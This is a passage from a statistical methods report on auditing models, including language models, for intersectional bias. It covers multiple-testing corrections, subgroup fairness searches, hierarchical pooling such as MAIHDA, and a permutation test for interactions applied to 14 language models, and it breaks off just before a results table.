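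The family of tests corrected together should match the claim. If an employer is deciding whether to use one model for three tasks, the family is that model's six tests. A claim about the worst interaction in the whole study draws on all 18 tests, so the family should include all 18. The auditor should choose the family before seeing the p-values, because afterwards it is easy to find one in which a favored result remains significant.

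With Benjamini–Hochberg, adding tests to the family can also make it easier to flag an interaction. Suppose the auditor adds ten main effects, all with p-values below 0.001, to the ten interactions in the earlier table. The p-value of 0.030 now ranks 14th of 20, so its threshold rises from 0.020 to 0.035, and the procedure flags four interactions instead of three. The limit on false discoveries still holds for the combined list, but the false discoveries will tend to be among the interactions. If the ten extra tests had p-values above 0.2 instead, only the interaction with a p-value of 0.001 would be flagged. An auditor who wants a guarantee about interactions should therefore keep main effects in a separate family.

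### Groups that nobody listed in advance

These procedures start from a list of tests, but an auditor may not know which groups to test. Ten two-valued attributes define more than 59,000 groups if a group can leave some attributes unspecified, as "older women of any race" does.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) studies how to search such a collection. Its opening example is a pure interaction. In a population split evenly by race and gender, a model accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so an audit of single attributes shows no disparity, even though the model rejects every Black woman.

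They also explain why an audit cannot demand fairness for every conceivable group. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong. They therefore consider only groups that a reasonably simple rule on the protected attributes can define. For each such group, they require that

(group's share of the population) × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ,

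where γ is a tolerance that the auditor sets. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The criterion measures a group's disparity and not its departure from an additive prediction, so main effects alone can also violate it.

Kearns and colleagues avoid checking each group separately by turning the search into a prediction problem. The auditor trains a simple classifier to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the decisions do not depend on those attributes, the classifier cannot do better than always predicting the more common decision. If it does better, that is evidence of unfairness involving the group the classifier picks out, or everyone outside that group. In the example, predicting "accept" for everyone except Black women is right 75% of the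 time, compared with 50% for always making the same prediction.

They prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can always find a violation, even when the groups are defined by simple combinations of attributes. But ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice. They applied these methods to a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes.

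### The dispute over small groups

Multiplying a group's difference in acceptance rate by its share of applicants makes tiny groups unlikely to cause false positives. Suppose a model accepts half of 10,000 applicants. The acceptance rate of a group of ten has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so among thousands of such groups, some will have very low acceptance rates by chance. Multiplying by the group's share of 0.001 reduces the standard error to 0.00016, compared with 0.0016 for a group of 1,000.

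Weighting each group's disparity by its size makes small groups unlikely to trigger true alarms as well as false ones. Himmelreich and colleagues object that a standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, least of all for groups with a history of discrimination. Under the weighted criterion, a group one-tenth the size of another may suffer a disparity ten times as large. With a tolerance of 0.01, groups that make up less than 1% of the data have no protection. Even if the model were wrong about every member of such a group and right about everyone else, the disparity multiplied by the group's share of the data would be below 0.01. Disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so a group that looks negligible in an audit may include many people.

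Himmelreich and colleagues also say that the weighting discourages auditors from collecting data. Suppose a model is right about 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the accuracy gap multiplied by the group's share is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If more data from the group raise its share to 20% and the accuracies stay the same, the result is 0.14. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model would pass with the original data and fail with the added data. When they restored increasing portions of small groups to four benchmark datasets, the measured unfairness rose for every small group in two datasets and followed a less regular pattern in the other two. When they enlarged the whole dataset instead, the measured unfairness stayed about level or fell.

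Kearns and colleagues already give part of a reply in the original paper, where they explain that reliable estimation requires some allowance for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this reason, and their own optimist's rule, which presumes that a model is fair until there is evidence otherwise, also lets larger disparities pass in smaller groups. But the allowance grows faster under the weighted criterion as groups get smaller. For a group one quarter the size, the weighted criterion tolerates a disparity four times as large, while a significance test tolerates one about twice as large. The significance test also depends on the number of group members observed, not on the group's share of the population, so an auditor can detect smaller disparities by collecting more cases.

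The objection is much weaker for audits that use invented cases. In a balanced factorial design, every full combination of attributes has the same share of the cases, so they all get equal weight. The objection matters most for records of real decisions, where the smallest groups have the least data and auditors can't create more.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès avoid the fixed weighting by giving each group its own margin of error. They define a group's disparity as its average on some measure, such as the error rate, minus a target, such as the average for everyone. Their method produces a lower limit for each group's disparity, and all the limits hold simultaneously with 95% probability. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the existing data.

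1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit's cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each group, calculate how far the disparity in the new sample exceeds the original estimate, and rescale the result so that large and small groups are comparable.
3. Record the largest rescaled value among all groups.
4. Repeat several hundred times and take the value that 95% of these maximums stay below.
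5. Convert this value back to each group's scale and subtract it from the group's estimate.

Recording the maximum accounts for both the number of groups and the overlap between them, as in the Westfall–Young method. Smaller groups get wider margins, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their share. Below a chosen minimum share of 1%, the margin grows faster because the bootstrap is unreliable for very small groups. For example, a group with a share of 0.5% gets a margin 2.8 times as wide as the square-root rule would give.

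The guarantee requires independent cases drawn from one population, a measure with a limited range, and groups defined by simple rules. It also holds only approximately until the sample is large. In one simulation, limits that should all have been correct at once 90% of the time were all correct 81% to 86% of the time with 100 to 400 cases, and 88% to 91% of the time with 800 or more.

Cherian and Candès flag groups by calculating a p-value for each one, using the bootstrap to estimate its standard error, and then applying Benjamini–Hochberg. They prove that this limits the false discovery rate in large samples under four conditions: the auditor knows the target in advance, no group is vanishingly small, the measure varies within every group, and either the groups do not overlap or the measure has only two values, such as right and wrong. They expect the procedure to work outside these conditions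 too. In tests on US census data, two of the three tasks broke the conditions, but the false discovery rate stayed well below its 10% limit.

One test of the procedure used records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The procedure searched for groups, defined by race, sex and age, that the software wrongly labeled high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. It flagged nearly every group under 25. Among African-American defendants, the excess errors were concentrated in the young. That result does not establish an interaction between race and age, because a large main effect of age could produce the same flags.

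An auditor could apply the method to interactions by using each cell's additive prediction as the target. But the proof would no longer apply, because the auditor has to estimate that prediction from the same data, which also makes the tests dependent. For a language model, the auditor should also resample whole prompts or names instead of single responses, because repeated responses violate the assumption that cases are independent.

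### Sharper tests and a tolerance for small gaps

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood. To test a proposed value for a group's disparity, this method weights the cases so that the disparity matches that value, keeping the weights as equal as possible. If the weights must be very uneven, the proposed value is implausible. The method doesn't require resampling or assume that the data follow a bell curve.

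*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared empirical likelihood with a basic version of Cherian and Candès's bootstrap in simulations with two to ten groups and 2,000 to 8,000 cases. The 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities in 94% to 95% of simulations with empirical likelihood and in 89% to 93% with the bootstrap. A simulation with ten groups and 4,000 cases took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with empirical likelihood, and about two seconds with a simplified version of empirical likelihood. The simplified version was somewhat less accurate with many groups and fewer cases.

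They also combine the method with Benjamini–Hochberg and prove that this limits false flags when groups do not overlap. False flags stayed below 2% in their simulation, but it had only two groups, so it is weak evidence about audits with hundreds. More seriously, their certification procedure certifies a model as fair whenever the test finds no significant disparity, so an auditor with very little data would certify almost any model. An equivalence test avoids this by requiring evidence that the disparity is small.

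*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) uses the null hypothesis that a disparity is within a tolerance set by the auditor, rather than exactly zero. This is useful for language models because an auditor who can submit unlimited prompts will eventually find that nearly every interaction differs from zero. With a suitable tolerance, the test would also not flag the tiny departures that rounding created in Rahul and colleagues' artificial data.

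The paper offers one test for certifying violations and two for screening, which allow more false alarms to miss fewer violations. In one simulation, 26 groups shared 1,000 cases, the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25. The results of each test went through the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the 5% level. The table compares the three tests with an ordinary one-sided t-test.

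| Test | Audits with a false flag when every disparity equals the tolerance | Violations found when every disparity exceeds it by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | 3% | 25% |
| Certification test | 5% | 29% |
| Screening test | 27% | 32% |
| More sensitive screening test | 90% | 59% |

The standard screening test is a poor choice here because it raises five times as many false flags as the certification test for only 3 points more power. The more sensitive screening test doubles the power, but nearly every audit contains a false flag, so its results can only be a starting point for further checks. The certification test has little advantage over the t-test on these bell-shaped data, but on skewed data it found 60% of violations that exceeded the tolerance by 0.10, compared with 28% for the t-test. Each figure in the table comes from only 100 simulated audits, so the false-flag rates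 are rough.

### Searching by swapping words

Some audits search for individual examples instead of testing group averages. *HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that replaces words referring to race, gender or body in existing texts, such as film reviews and court documents. Its dictionary of replacements comes from 150,000 annotated social media posts.

For each text, the tool changes words for two attributes at once. It discards the new version if its grammatical structure differs from the original's. This check removed about 98% of 132 million altered texts, a total that includes texts with a single swap. The tool then runs a model on the remaining versions and records a bias whenever the output differs from the original text's output. The bias counts as hidden if neither swap alone changes the output. For example, GPT-3.5 classified a film review as negative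 in its original form, after "British" became "Pakistani", and after "people" became "trans women", but as positive when both changes were made.

Across 18 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and smaller models such as BERT, 14.61% of the texts with two swaps changed the output, and 16.62% of those changes were hidden. These models are older and are included here only to illustrate the method.

A hidden bias in this sense may not be an interaction. Two small additive effects may together change the model's answer when neither would alone, as with the interview cut-off in an earlier example.

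The rule also counts answer changes that have nothing to do with identity. Suppose a model's answer changes 5% of the time after any edit, independently for each version. In about 4.5% of texts (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95), the answer would then change after both swaps together but after neither swap alone. Souani and colleagues set Llama 2's temperature to zero to reduce randomness, but a model can still react to irrelevant wording. Their results suggest that such reactions are common. When GPT-3.5 had to assign labels from a list of 100 to European Union laws, 91% of the double swaps changed its answer, compared with 7% when it had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A law can have several labels, and any change among them counts as bias. Some swaps also change the meaning of the text. In one published example, a "funny and cute" film becomes "funny and manly", which could reasonably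 affect a judgment of sentiment.

The paper reports that its grammar check removes false positives, by which it means changed outputs from texts that fail the check, not errors due to chance. An auditor could estimate chance errors by making neutral double swaps, such as one British city for another and one weekday for another, and counting how often the output changes. Until then, the tool's findings are only candidates, because a search through millions of altered texts will find many striking examples even in a model that treats everyone alike.

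### Screening first and confirming on fresh data

When there are too many possible groups to test, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data in two. The auditor uses one part to find a short list of groups, for instance with a decision tree that divides people by their attributes, and the other part to test only those groups. The search can be as liberal as the auditor likes because the second part of the data isn't used to choose the groups, so the auditor only needs to correct for multiple testing across the groups on the list.

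An auditor who can query the model again does not have to split the data. Suppose the auditor screens 738 cells and keeps the 20 that depart most from their additive predictions. The Bonferroni threshold is 3.02 standard errors for 20 tests, instead of 3.98 for 738. The auditor writes 250 new profiles for each candidate and submits each profile in four versions, which takes 1,000 responses per candidate and 20,000 in total. If responses have a standard deviation of 10 points and the responses to any two versions of a profile have a correlation of 0.5, each test has about 93% power to detect a difference of differences of 4 points, half the size of the one in the invented table. Testing all 738 cells this way would take 738,000 responses.

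The new data must test whether the interaction holds beyond the original examples. If a cell stood out because of a few odd names, submitting the same names again will reproduce the result, so the auditor should draw new names as well as new profiles. To test an interaction found in one of HInter's film reviews, the auditor should apply the same two swaps to many other reviews. The model must also be the same version as before. New estimates for all 20 candidates, including those that fail the test, show how large the interactions are without the exaggeration that comes from selecting the most extreme results.

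Confirming candidates on separate data loses more statistical power when the auditor has only records of past decisions, because those records must be split. Suppose a Bonferroni test of all 738 cells would detect an interaction 80% of the time with the full data. If the auditor instead uses half the records to choose 20 candidates and the other half to test them, the interaction must be among the 20 and then pass a test with half the data. The probability of both is a little under 60% if few other cells have real interactions. When the list of cells is fixed and no more data can be collected, the auditor does better to test the whole list once, with a correction, and to reserve splitting for searches in which nobody could have written the list beforehand.

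## Hierarchical models that share information between groups

Partial pooling pulls noisy cell estimates toward a common prediction, most strongly for cells with the least data. Statisticians call models that do this hierarchical, or multilevel, because the models describe variation within cells and variation between cells separately.

### How much weight a cell's own data gets

Suppose an auditor has measured how far each cell's average lies from its additive prediction. These raw departures vary partly because the true interactions differ from cell to cell and partly by chance. Partial pooling multiplies each raw departure by

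weight = between-cell variance / (between-cell variance + within-cell variance / *n*).

The between-cell variance measures how much the true interactions vary across cells, the within-cell variance measures how much responses in the same cell vary, and *n* is the number of responses in the cell. If these variances are 0.02 and 1, a cell with 20 responses gets a weight of 0.02/(0.02 + 1/20), or about 0.29, so a raw departure of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.14. A cell with 500 responses gets a weight of about 0.91, so the same departure shrinks only to about 0.45.

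The auditor estimates the between-cell variance from the data. With 20 responses per cell, chance alone gives the raw departures a variance of 1/20, or 0.05. If their observed variance is 0.07, the estimate is the extra 0.02. If the observed variance is 0.05 or less, the estimate is zero, and pooling sets every interaction to zero.

The estimate for each cell also depends on the common prediction it is pooled toward. In the invented table from the start of this report, Black women average 60, the overall average is 69 and the additive prediction for Black women is 62. With a weight of one half, pooling toward the overall average gives 64.5, while pooling toward the additive prediction gives 61. A model that includes main effects pools toward the additive prediction, so it distorts the cell averages less.

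### MAIHDA step by step

The best-known hierarchical method for intersectional data is multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), which comes from social epidemiology. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated data for 33,000 people, loosely modeled on a US health survey. The outcome is HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. Combining two sexes, three racial or ethnic groups, four education levels, four income levels and four age bands gives 384 cells.

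1. Fit a model with cells only, in which each person's score is the overall average plus a departure for the cell plus a departure for the individual. The variance between cells is 9.33 and the variance within them is 90.26.
2. Calculate the share of the variance that lies between cells. It is 9.33/(9.33 + 90.26), or 9.4%.
3. Add the main effects of the five attributes. The cell departures now measure only what the main effects leave unexplained, and their variance falls to 0.80.
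4. Calculate the share of the between-cell variance that the main effects explain. It is (9.33 − 0.80)/9.33, or 91.4%.
5. Read each remaining cell departure as that cell's interaction, and note the cells whose 95% interval excludes zero.

The second model describes all 384 cells with 13 coefficients and one between-cell variance, while an ordinary regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients.

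Gaps between cells can be large even when the share of variance between cells is small, because the share also depends on how much individuals differ. Evans and colleagues cite a study of birthweight in which only 2.9% of the variance among single births lay between cells, yet the predicted averages of the highest and lowest cells differed by 388 grams. In a language model audit, the share depends on how varied the auditor makes the résumés, so comparing it across audits means little.

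Main effects can explain a high share of the between-cell variance even when there is a serious interaction. Suppose 383 of the 384 cells followed their additive predictions exactly and one departed by 10 units, more than twice the gap of 4.45 between Black and white people in the simulated data. That cell would add only 100/384, or 0.26, to the between-cell variance, and the main effects would still explain about 97% of it.

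For yes-or-no outcomes, the same steps use log-odds. Evans and colleagues then express each cell departure as a difference in probability by calculating the cell's predicted rate with and without it. Main effects in the model still add on the log-odds scale, so the choice of scale affects these interactions too.

### The dispute over main effects

In 2020, Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues questioned how researchers interpret the coefficients in these models, and Evans, Leckie and Merlo replied the same year. The invented table shows why interpretation is difficult. The earlier regression, which used 0/1 coding and a product term, gave a gender coefficient of −2. MAIHDA leaves out the product term, so with cells of equal size it gives −6, the average gender gap across both races.

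When cells differ in size, the additive prediction also depends on how many people each cell contains. Suppose the table's averages come from 90 white men (74), 10 white women (72), 10 Black men (70) and 90 Black women (60). A fit that weights cells by size stays close to the two large cells, so it puts Black women only 0.4 points below their additive prediction, and white women and Black men 3.6 points above theirs. With equal weights, each group's average is 2 points from its prediction. MAIHDA's weights fall between these extremes, so its interaction for Black women would lie between −0.4 and −2 even before shrinkage.

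According to the tutorial, the 2020 reply treats the model's overall average as precision-weighted, lying between the average across people and the average across cells. Evans and colleagues advise readers to treat the main effects as an overall pattern and combine them into one additive baseline for each cell instead of interpreting them one at a time. This explains what the model estimates, but the baseline still depends on cell sizes. An auditor who writes the test cases can avoid this problem by putting the same number of cases in every cell.

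### Whether pooling can replace correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that partial pooling usually makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. They doubt that effects are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about estimates with the wrong sign or a badly wrong size. A correction widens the intervals but does not shrink exaggerated estimates. Partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other, which makes claims about differences more conservative and loses less power than a correction does.

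Their example is a program for premature and underweight infants at eight sites. Without correction, the program had a significant effect at seven sites. Limiting the false discovery rate left six, and a Bonferroni correction left five. They would instead fit one model in which the eight effects come from a common distribution. They acknowledge that this makes the results depend more on the model.

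Flagging a cell when its pooled interval excludes zero is still a decision rule with a threshold. Pooling multiplies the estimate by the weight but multiplies its standard error only by the square root of the weight, so the interval excludes zero when the raw departure is more than 1.96/√weight standard errors from zero. With the variances of 0.02 and 1 used above, the threshold for a cell with 20 responses is 3.67 standard errors, close to the Bonferroni threshold of 3.98 for 738 cells. For a cell with 500 responses it is 2.06, close to the uncorrected threshold of 1.96. The Bonferroni and uncorrected thresholds are the same for cells of any size.

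The argument works very well when there are no interactions. With 738 cells of 20 responses each, uncorrected tests would flag about 37 cells by chance. A hierarchical model would estimate the between-cell variance as zero about half the time, and rarely as far above zero. Even if the estimate were 0.003, a cell would have to lie more than 8 standard errors from its additive prediction to count as a finding.

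It works less well when a few interactions are large and the rest are absent. Suppose 664 of 738 cells have no interaction and the interactions in the other 74 have a variance of 0.2. The variance across all cells is still 0.02, so the weights do not change. The table gives the expected results with 500 responses per cell and independent tests.

| Rule | Real interactions found, out of 74 | False positives |
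|---|---|---|
| Pooled 95% interval excludes zero | 62 | 26 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 57 | 3 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 51 | fewer than 1 |

About 30% of the cells flagged after pooling would be false positives. The 74 large interactions raise the estimated between-cell variance, which weakens the protection against false positives in the other cells. If the interactions followed the bell curve that the model assumes, with the same variance, pooling would flag about 395 cells and get the direction wrong in only one or two.

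Even if the 664 interactions were tiny rather than exactly zero, as Gelman and colleagues could argue, about half of the 26 flags would point in the wrong direction and the pooled estimates would still be far too large. Gelman and colleagues are most concerned about these two kinds of error.

The disagreement is therefore about how many interactions are real and how large they are. Gelman and colleagues consider false discovery methods better suited to genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero, than to social science, where most effects are small but real. Auditors do not know in advance which pattern a language model will show, but they can simulate both with their own cell sizes before deciding whether to add a correction.

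Published simulations give some support to pooling. Evans and colleagues, citing Bell, Holman and Jones (2019), write that shrinkage partly overcomes the multiple-testing problem. They also cite simulations in which MAIHDA estimated outcomes accurately with an average of only 10.4 people per cell, and caution that nobody has thoroughly investigated how far this result generalizes. But pooling can bring most estimates closer to the truth and still produce false positives, as it does in the example above, where there are 26.

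### Small groups that are treated differently

Pooling makes unusual results in small cells harder to detect. Suppose a model's true average response to one group is half a standard deviation above the additive prediction, and the between-cell variance is again 0.02. With 20 responses from that group, the pooled estimate will average 0.14 standard deviations. The chance of flagging the group is about 8%, compared with 61% for a single uncorrected test and 4% with Bonferroni for 738 cells. Reaching 80% power takes about 52 responses with pooling, compared with 32 for the single test.

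Pooling can also miss a cell that Bonferroni would catch. In the earlier example, only one of the 384 cells departs from its additive prediction, by 10 units. If that cell has 20 people, its raw departure is 4.7 standard errors from zero, well past the Bonferroni threshold of 3.8. But because the other 383 cells show no departure, the between-cell variance is only 0.26, and the cell's raw departure gets a weight of only 0.05. The estimate shrinks to about half a unit, and its interval includes zero.

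Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, notes that estimates for very small cells shrink toward the overall average and provide little information about the group. When Humbert divided survey data from more than 42,000 people at European research organizations by eight attributes, only 1,127 of the 5,760 possible cells contained anyone. Of those 1,127 cells, 22% had ten or more people and 39% had just one.

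Researchers have proposed minimum cell sizes from about 5 to 50, but no single minimum can work because the weight in the formula depends on the variances as well as *n*. A cell's own data gets half the weight when *n* equals the within-cell variance divided by the between-cell variance. This threshold is 50 responses in the example with variances of 0.02 and 1. In the tutorial's data, it is about 10 people for the model with cells only and 113 for the model that also includes main effects. About 72% of the tutorial's cells have fewer than 100 people, so pooling in the model with main effects cuts their estimated interactions by more than half.

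Evans and colleagues warn that true interactions can go undetected in small cells, and advise checking whether the smallest cells all belong to one minority. If they do, the model will shrink estimates most for the people an intersectional audit is meant to protect. An auditor should report the raw average and the number of cases beside each pooled estimate, and collect more cases where the raw and pooled values differ widely. A distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve also helps, because it shrinks extreme estimates less.

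### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, share information between groups in another way. They fit a regression to the cell averages, with a coefficient for each attribute value and one for each full combination. They can also add other features of the cases, such as how many times patients have been in hospital. The method, called lasso, chooses the coefficients that minimize

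Σ (prediction − cell average)² / variance of cell average + λ Σ |coefficient|.

The second term penalizes large coefficients. The predictions equal the raw cell averages when λ is zero, and every cell gets the same prediction when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by repeatedly fitting the regression to nine-tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. Lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so it suits audits in which most interactions are absent.

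They tested the method on hospital records of diabetes patients, where a simple model predicted who would soon return to hospital. They treated 73,988 admissions as the ground truth and drew samples of 5,000 from them. Combining race, age and gender gave 32 groups. Nearly half of these had fewer than 25 people in a sample, and one group, Hispanic women over 80, had six.

Structured regression estimated the groups' true results much more accurately than raw averages did, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. Simple partial pooling was about as accurate, slightly worse in small groups and slightly better in large ones. It pooled toward the overall average, so the comparison may understate how well a model with main effects, such as MAIHDA's second model, would do.

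Herlihy and colleagues test for interactions separately, by checking whether adding interaction terms to a regression with main effects improves the fit by more than chance would explain. This single test covers all the interactions, so it avoids the multiple testing problem, but it does not identify which cells are responsible. They do not interpret individual lasso coefficients because these varied too much to be reliable.

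In Herlihy and colleagues' second dataset, the result of the interaction test depends on whether recordings of the same speaker count as independent observations. The dataset contains 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers, with the error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems from a 2020 study. When every recording was treated as independent, the interaction between race and gender was significant for all five systems (p < 0.001). When Herlihy and colleagues averaged each speaker's recordings and analyzed the 105 averages, they found clear effects of race and gender but no significant interaction. They take this as evidence that the effects are additive, but not as proof that there is no interaction.

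They also ran the test on simulated outcomes for the diabetes patients. It correctly found an interaction between age and race when they had built one in (p = 0.002), and found none when the outcome depended on age alone or on age and race added together. But when the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses, the test found a false interaction between age and race (p < 0.001), even though the regression included that number. This is possibly because the regression used each group's average number of diagnoses in the sample, while the outcome depended on the average in the full data. They report only one result per pattern, so the experiment shows that such an error can happen but not how often.

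### Different tests for large and small groups

Ferrara and colleagues choose a test for each group based on its size, without sharing information between groups. For each group, they count the favorable and unfavorable decisions inside and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a standard large-sample test of the gap in favorable decision rates. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different rates are before they see the data, and update it with the four counts. They then draw many pairs of rates from the updated distribution, calculate the gap for each pair, and flag the group if the middle 95% of the gaps excludes zero.

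This matters most for the smallest groups. In US census data, one group consisted of two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other". The large-sample formula put the gap between −20.4 and −19.2 percentage points, which is far too precise for a sample of two. Bootstrap resampling gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points, so the Bayesian method did not flag the group. For the 1,522 Black people in the same data, the Bayesian and large-sample intervals were nearly identical.

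The Bayesian test has a different weakness from partial pooling. Its default prior pulls each group's estimated rate toward 50% instead of toward the rates of similar groups, because it has the same effect as adding one favorable and one unfavorable decision to the group's record. Suppose an employer selects 10% of applicants but none of the eight from one group. The estimate for that group is then 1/10, or 10%, so the employer appears to treat the group like everyone else. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on earlier data. For the two girls, these lowered the upper end of the interval from +48.8 points to between 0 and +3.7, depending on the strength of the prior.

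The published procedure compares each group with everyone outside it, which does not test for interactions, because a main effect of race alone can flag Black women. It also tests every group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of groups. An auditor could adapt it by drawing possible approval rates for all four cells of a two-by-two table of race and gender, calculating the difference between the two racial groups' gender gaps in each draw, and checking whether the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero. An auditor who tested many tables this way would still need to correct for the number of tests.

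### An early language model audit without interactions

Language model auditors used hierarchical models before most of them applied the method to combinations of attributes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. They had a language model write 96 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as granting a loan or a visa, and kept 70 after reviewing them. They then described the person in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 70 × 9 × 3 × 5 = 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes" and converted it to log-odds.

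Tamkin and colleagues' regression has main effects for age, gender and race, plus random effects that let each attribute's effect differ between questions. It therefore pools estimates across questions but not across combinations of attributes. If the effect of being Black appears unusually large in visa decisions, the model pulls that estimate toward the average across all 70 questions. Tamkin and colleagues note that simple differences between averages gave very similar overall effects, as expected when every question appears with every combination of attributes.

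Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people of color over white men, and it disfavored people over 60. The differences by race and for non-binary people were smaller when names replaced explicit labels. These results don't show how it treated combinations of attributes. The regression has no interaction between race and gender, so its prediction for Black women is the sum of the two separate effects. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding interaction terms.

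A model with only main effects can miss a difference that is specific to one subgroup. *Understanding unequal ageing* (Holman and Walker, 2020) gives the example of a study of referrals for a heart procedure. The study fitted only main effects and concluded that doctors referred men more often than women, and white patients more often than Black patients. Adding the interaction between race and sex showed that Black women were the only group with lower odds of referral.

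An auditor could have run a similar check on the data from Claude 2.0 by adding a random effect for each combination of age, gender and race, as in MAIHDA's second model, and estimating all 135 interactions. Each combination appears once with each of the 70 questions, so the design is balanced and differences between questions cancel when combinations are compared. With the variances of 0.02 and 1 from the first example, each combination's own data would get a weight of about 0.58.

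## How the methods perform on data where the truth is known

The true interactions in a real model's answers are unknown, so when two methods flag different cells, nobody can tell which is right. Rahul and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial datasets from real answers, some without interactions and some with interactions of a chosen size. They ran their own test and several published methods on these datasets, then used their test to audit 14 language models.

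### Ten thousand personas and 82 questions

The study uses 10,000 fictional Indian personas. Each has a caste or community and one of three gender identities, five age groups, four sexual orientations, six socioeconomic levels and six religions. Each persona appears in one of 50 short scenes, such as a crowd waiting for a ferry, with one sentence for each attribute. A model rates the persona on 82 items from five questionnaires, one item per prompt. It rates statements such as "This person is the life of the party" from 1 to 5, and symptoms of anxiety and depression from 0 to 3.

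Thirteen of the fourteen models are open models with up to 24 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families. The other is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All fourteen answered at temperature zero.

The six attributes form 971 pairs of values. Rahul and colleagues dropped 186 caste–religion pairs because religion depends on caste in their design. They also dropped the 47 small caste–class cells mentioned earlier, which left 738 pairs. They analyzed the answers both item by item and as nine scale scores, each of which combines the items for one trait, such as extraversion or anxiety.

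### Shuffled labels and flipped signs

The auditor judges whether a cell's result could be due to chance by comparing it with results from null datasets, artificial datasets in which the null hypothesis is true. How the auditor builds these datasets determines which null hypothesis the test can reject.

The shuffle null randomly reassigns identity labels among the personas, which removes main effects as well as interactions. The test can therefore reject the null when there are main effects but no interaction. Model A from the earlier example scores Black women 3 points below the overall average, Black applicants 2 points below and women 1 point below. The single-attribute criterion gives Black women an excess of 1 point, although the effects of race and gender simply add. With 2,500 résumés per group, shuffled labels would rarely produce an excess above 0.3, so the test would reject the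 null hypothesis that identity makes no difference.

The Freedman–Lane null (Freedman and Lane, 1983) keeps the main effects. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, explain that when main effects may be present, an auditor cannot simply shuffle the raw data, because they are not interchangeable even if there is no interaction. The Freedman–Lane method first fits a regression without the effect under test. It then shuffles only the residuals, the parts of the answers that the regression does not predict, and adds them back to the predictions. In model A, every null dataset would keep averages close to 74, 72, 70 and 68. The excess for Black women would be about 1 point in the null datasets too, so the observed value would not be unusual.

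*Permutation testing in high-dimensional linear models* (2020) reports that the method's false positive rate and power stay very close to those of the standard F-test when the noise follows a bell curve, as the F-test assumes. Auditors with several outcomes can combine the method with corrections based on resampling, according to *Multiple testing* (2026).

### The test step by step

Rahul and colleagues call their test ADDIS. It works as follows.

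1. Fit a regression with main effects for all six attributes and no interactions. This splits each persona's answers into a prediction and a residual.
2. Average the residuals of the personas in each cell. The result has one entry per trait (or per item), and its length is the cell's distance from its additive prediction.
3. Build a null dataset by keeping every prediction, reversing the signs of a random half or so of the personas' residuals, and adding the two parts together. An interaction pushes all the residuals in a cell the same way, so the reversals cancel it. The main effects and the amount of noise stay the same.
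4. Refit the regression to the null dataset and recalculate every cell's distance. Repeat this for 2,000 null datasets.
5. Standardize the distances. For each cell, subtract the mean of its real and null distances and divide by their standard deviation. Without this step, small cells would look extreme because their averages are noisier.
6. Record the largest standardized distance in each null dataset. Flag every real cell whose standardized distance exceeds 95% of these maximums.

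The last step is the maximum-statistic method from the section on false positives, and it aims for a family-wise error rate of 5%.

Reversing the signs of residuals instead of shuffling them allows some cells to be noisier than others, but Winkler and colleagues explain that the residuals must be independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Independence is doubtful here because about 200 personas share each scene, and the scene affected the answers more than identity did in all 13 open models. When Rahul and colleagues left scenes out of the regression, the family-wise error rate reached 23.5% for one model. Including scenes brought the rate close to 5%, and at least 94% of the cells flagged in each model stayed significant.

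### How the single-attribute criterion performs

The benchmark starts from the real answers of three models. To remove every interaction, Rahul and colleagues gave each persona the overall average answer plus the separate shifts for its six attribute values. They then took the part of the persona's real answer that these shifts do not explain, gave it a random sign, and added it. In some datasets they also planted interactions in a few chosen cells.

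The table gives the results for scale scores. The first two numeric columns come from datasets with no planted interactions, and the last two come from datasets with planted interactions about one residual standard deviation in size.

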